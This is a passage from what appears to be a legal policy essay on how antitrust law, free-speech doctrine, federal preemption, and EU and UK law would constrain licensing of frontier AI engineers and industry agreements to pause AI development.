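Competition law can restrict regulators whose members could profit from excluding competitors. In North Carolina, dentists complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth for less money. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering whiteners and their suppliers to stop, although state law did not mention whitening, and many whiteners left the market. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board was not exempt from federal antitrust law.

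A state can normally replace competition with regulation. But if active members of an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is exempt from antitrust law only when the state has clearly chosen to restrict competition and actively supervises the board. A state official with no stake in the market must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, not merely have the power to do so, and must be able to veto or change them.

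Suppose California created a licensing board with a majority of engineers from frontier developers. If the board refused licences to a start-up's staff, a state official would have to examine the reasons before the refusal took effect. California could avoid this requirement by giving most seats to people outside the industry. State review would delay decisions, but a board of mostly outsiders would require the state to find members who understand the work or pay for expert staff.

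Federal SROs fall under different precedents. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could face an antitrust claim for making its members cut their wire connections to two Texas dealers without explaining why. In 1975 the Court exempted the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC had authority over them and actively reviewed them. Developers would not want to spend years finding out which precedent covered them, so the statute should state the exemption.

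### Agreements to slow down

AI companies without an antitrust exemption can usually still share warnings, test methods and information about security flaws lawfully, provided they do not use the meetings to discuss prices or launch plans. A common minimum test is more open to legal challenge, but it could survive if any developer can use it and it does not simply protect the largest ones. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the central legal limit on this kind of self-regulation.

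An agreement among AI companies to delay releases or cap training computation is much riskier under antitrust law, because it restricts what they offer. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. Courts would give AI companies the same answer if they argued that competition makes their models unsafe.

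The government has also challenged agreements to slow technology. In 1969 it sued American carmakers for jointly delaying pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers' agreement harmed the public, whereas a pause on dangerous AI might protect it. A court might treat such a pause differently, but companies that agreed to one would risk criminal charges and triple damages. Anthropic's six-week training delay avoids this problem because a company can legally slow down on its own.

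The White House accord gives the companies little protection from antitrust claims, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that had propped up prices. Thomas suggests that the president could instead use the Defense Production Act, which allows government-sponsored voluntary agreements and shields companies that follow them from such claims. Congress could create a more durable exemption for safety measures that the supervisor approves in advance, after consulting antitrust officials. The exemption should not cover agreements on prices, wages or the division of customers, and each approval should expire after a year or two. The companies could not coordinate a pause until the supervisor approved it, so the law would need to give the supervisor a short deadline in emergencies.

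### When the work is also speech

Free speech law protects, to some degree, AI researchers' papers, published code and arguments about risks. A government cannot remove this protection by calling the activity licensed work. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. It still allowed the government to require some factual disclosures about a professional's services, and to regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court sided with a Colorado counsellor who argued that the state was restricting what she said to clients, not just regulating treatment.

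Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 for practising engineering without a licence after he wrote to officials that traffic lights gave drivers too little time to clear a junction. He had an engineering degree but no licence. He sued, the state admitted violating his rights, and in 2018 a federal judge ruled that he could criticise the lights and call himself an engineer. An AI board that punished unlicensed people for criticising a safety test would probably lose in court too.

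Requiring a licence before anyone publishes a research paper would be harder still to defend, because American courts are most hostile to rules that stop speech in advance. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The case suggests that a narrow ban on publishing specific instructions for a weapon might survive, but it offers little support for licensing research on how to train models.

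Code has more limited protection as speech because it also makes a machine do something. Appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that programmers express ideas in code, but the 2001 court still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The argument that model weights are speech is weaker, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech, and a developer could argue that publishing them lets other researchers study and criticise the model.

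A licence should therefore cover actions, such as starting a very large training run or releasing dangerous weights, but not papers, ordinary code or public criticism. A regulator that wants to stop a release of weights should have to decide within a fixed period and defend its reasons promptly in court. The drawback of these limits is that an unlicensed researcher could publish a method that helps others build a dangerous model. The regulator could control the large training runs that use the method but not the spread of the method itself.

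### State licences and federal law

American states do most occupational licensing, but Congress can regulate interstate commerce and has already directed federal agencies to license pilots and nuclear operators. Customers use frontier models across state lines, so Congress could create a federal AI licence.

The federal government could not order state engineering boards to run the examination, because it may not commandeer state officials. It can, however, let a state choose between following federal standards and leaving regulation to the federal government. The Sixth Circuit upheld such a choice in the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which lets a state collect the Horseracing Authority's fees or leave the Authority to collect them. A state that declines to collect them may not charge its own fees for the same purposes.

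Federal licences and regulations can override state licensing laws. Florida tried to stop a man who was not a lawyer from preparing patent applications, but in 1963 the Supreme Court held that his federal registration entitled him to do so. In 1992 the Court held that federal workplace safety rules displaced Illinois's licensing requirements for hazardous-waste workers, even though those requirements were also meant to protect the public. An AI law that leaves its effect on state licences unclear would make years of similar litigation likely.

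Until Congress acts, a state could probably require licences for frontier work within its borders and set conditions for models sold there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rules even though most of the farmers they affected lived elsewhere. But an engineer who worked for offices in four states might need four licences. States could negotiate a compact to recognise each other's licences, as many have for doctors.

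The simplest federal solution would be a single licence for the dangerous decisions, with states keeping their ordinary laws on fraud, negligence and retaliation. Developers would have one examination and one set of rules for those decisions. The public would lose a safeguard, because a state could not impose a stricter licence if the federal supervisor stopped doing its job.

### Europe and Britain

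The European Union also limits delegation. In 1958 its top court considered two private-law bodies in Brussels that ran a levy for scrap metal. It held that European authorities could delegate clearly defined tasks under supervision, but not broad policy choices. The EU has since used private expertise within this limit. Private standards bodies write technical standards at the European Commission's request, and companies that follow an approved standard are presumed to comply with the law.

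The EU has a similar arrangement for the largest AI models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with developers and others, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025. Developers may sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, or they may demonstrate compliance another way. If the code had been inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. This arrangement relies on experts for drafting without letting an industry body punish its members, but officials must assess the code and enforce the Act.

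EU countries mostly set their own rules for professional licences, but they must show that any new restriction on entry is proportionate. European competition law allows some restrictions that a profession needs. In 2002, the EU's top court accepted that the Dutch bar could protect lawyers' independence by forbidding them to form partnerships with accountants. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts. If AI companies agreed to slow down together, an antitrust exemption passed by Congress would not protect them from a European case.

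Britain has far fewer constitutional obstacles because Parliament can give a private body almost any power by passing a law. Britain has also let private bodies regulate without statutory powers. The Takeover Panel, which financial firms helped set up, began enforcing rules on company takeovers this way in 1968. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions because it performed a public function, and Parliament later gave it a statutory basis. Royal charters are a lighter form of recognition. BCS already has one and can award chartered titles, but a charter of this kind does not stop people without the title from doing the work.

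British ministers can also exempt agreements from competition law for exceptional reasons of public policy, as they did in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. Britain could therefore authorise an AI safety agreement much faster than the United States probably could. But a government with a parliamentary majority can remove a profession's powers almost as easily as it grants them, as happened to British doctors and solicitors.
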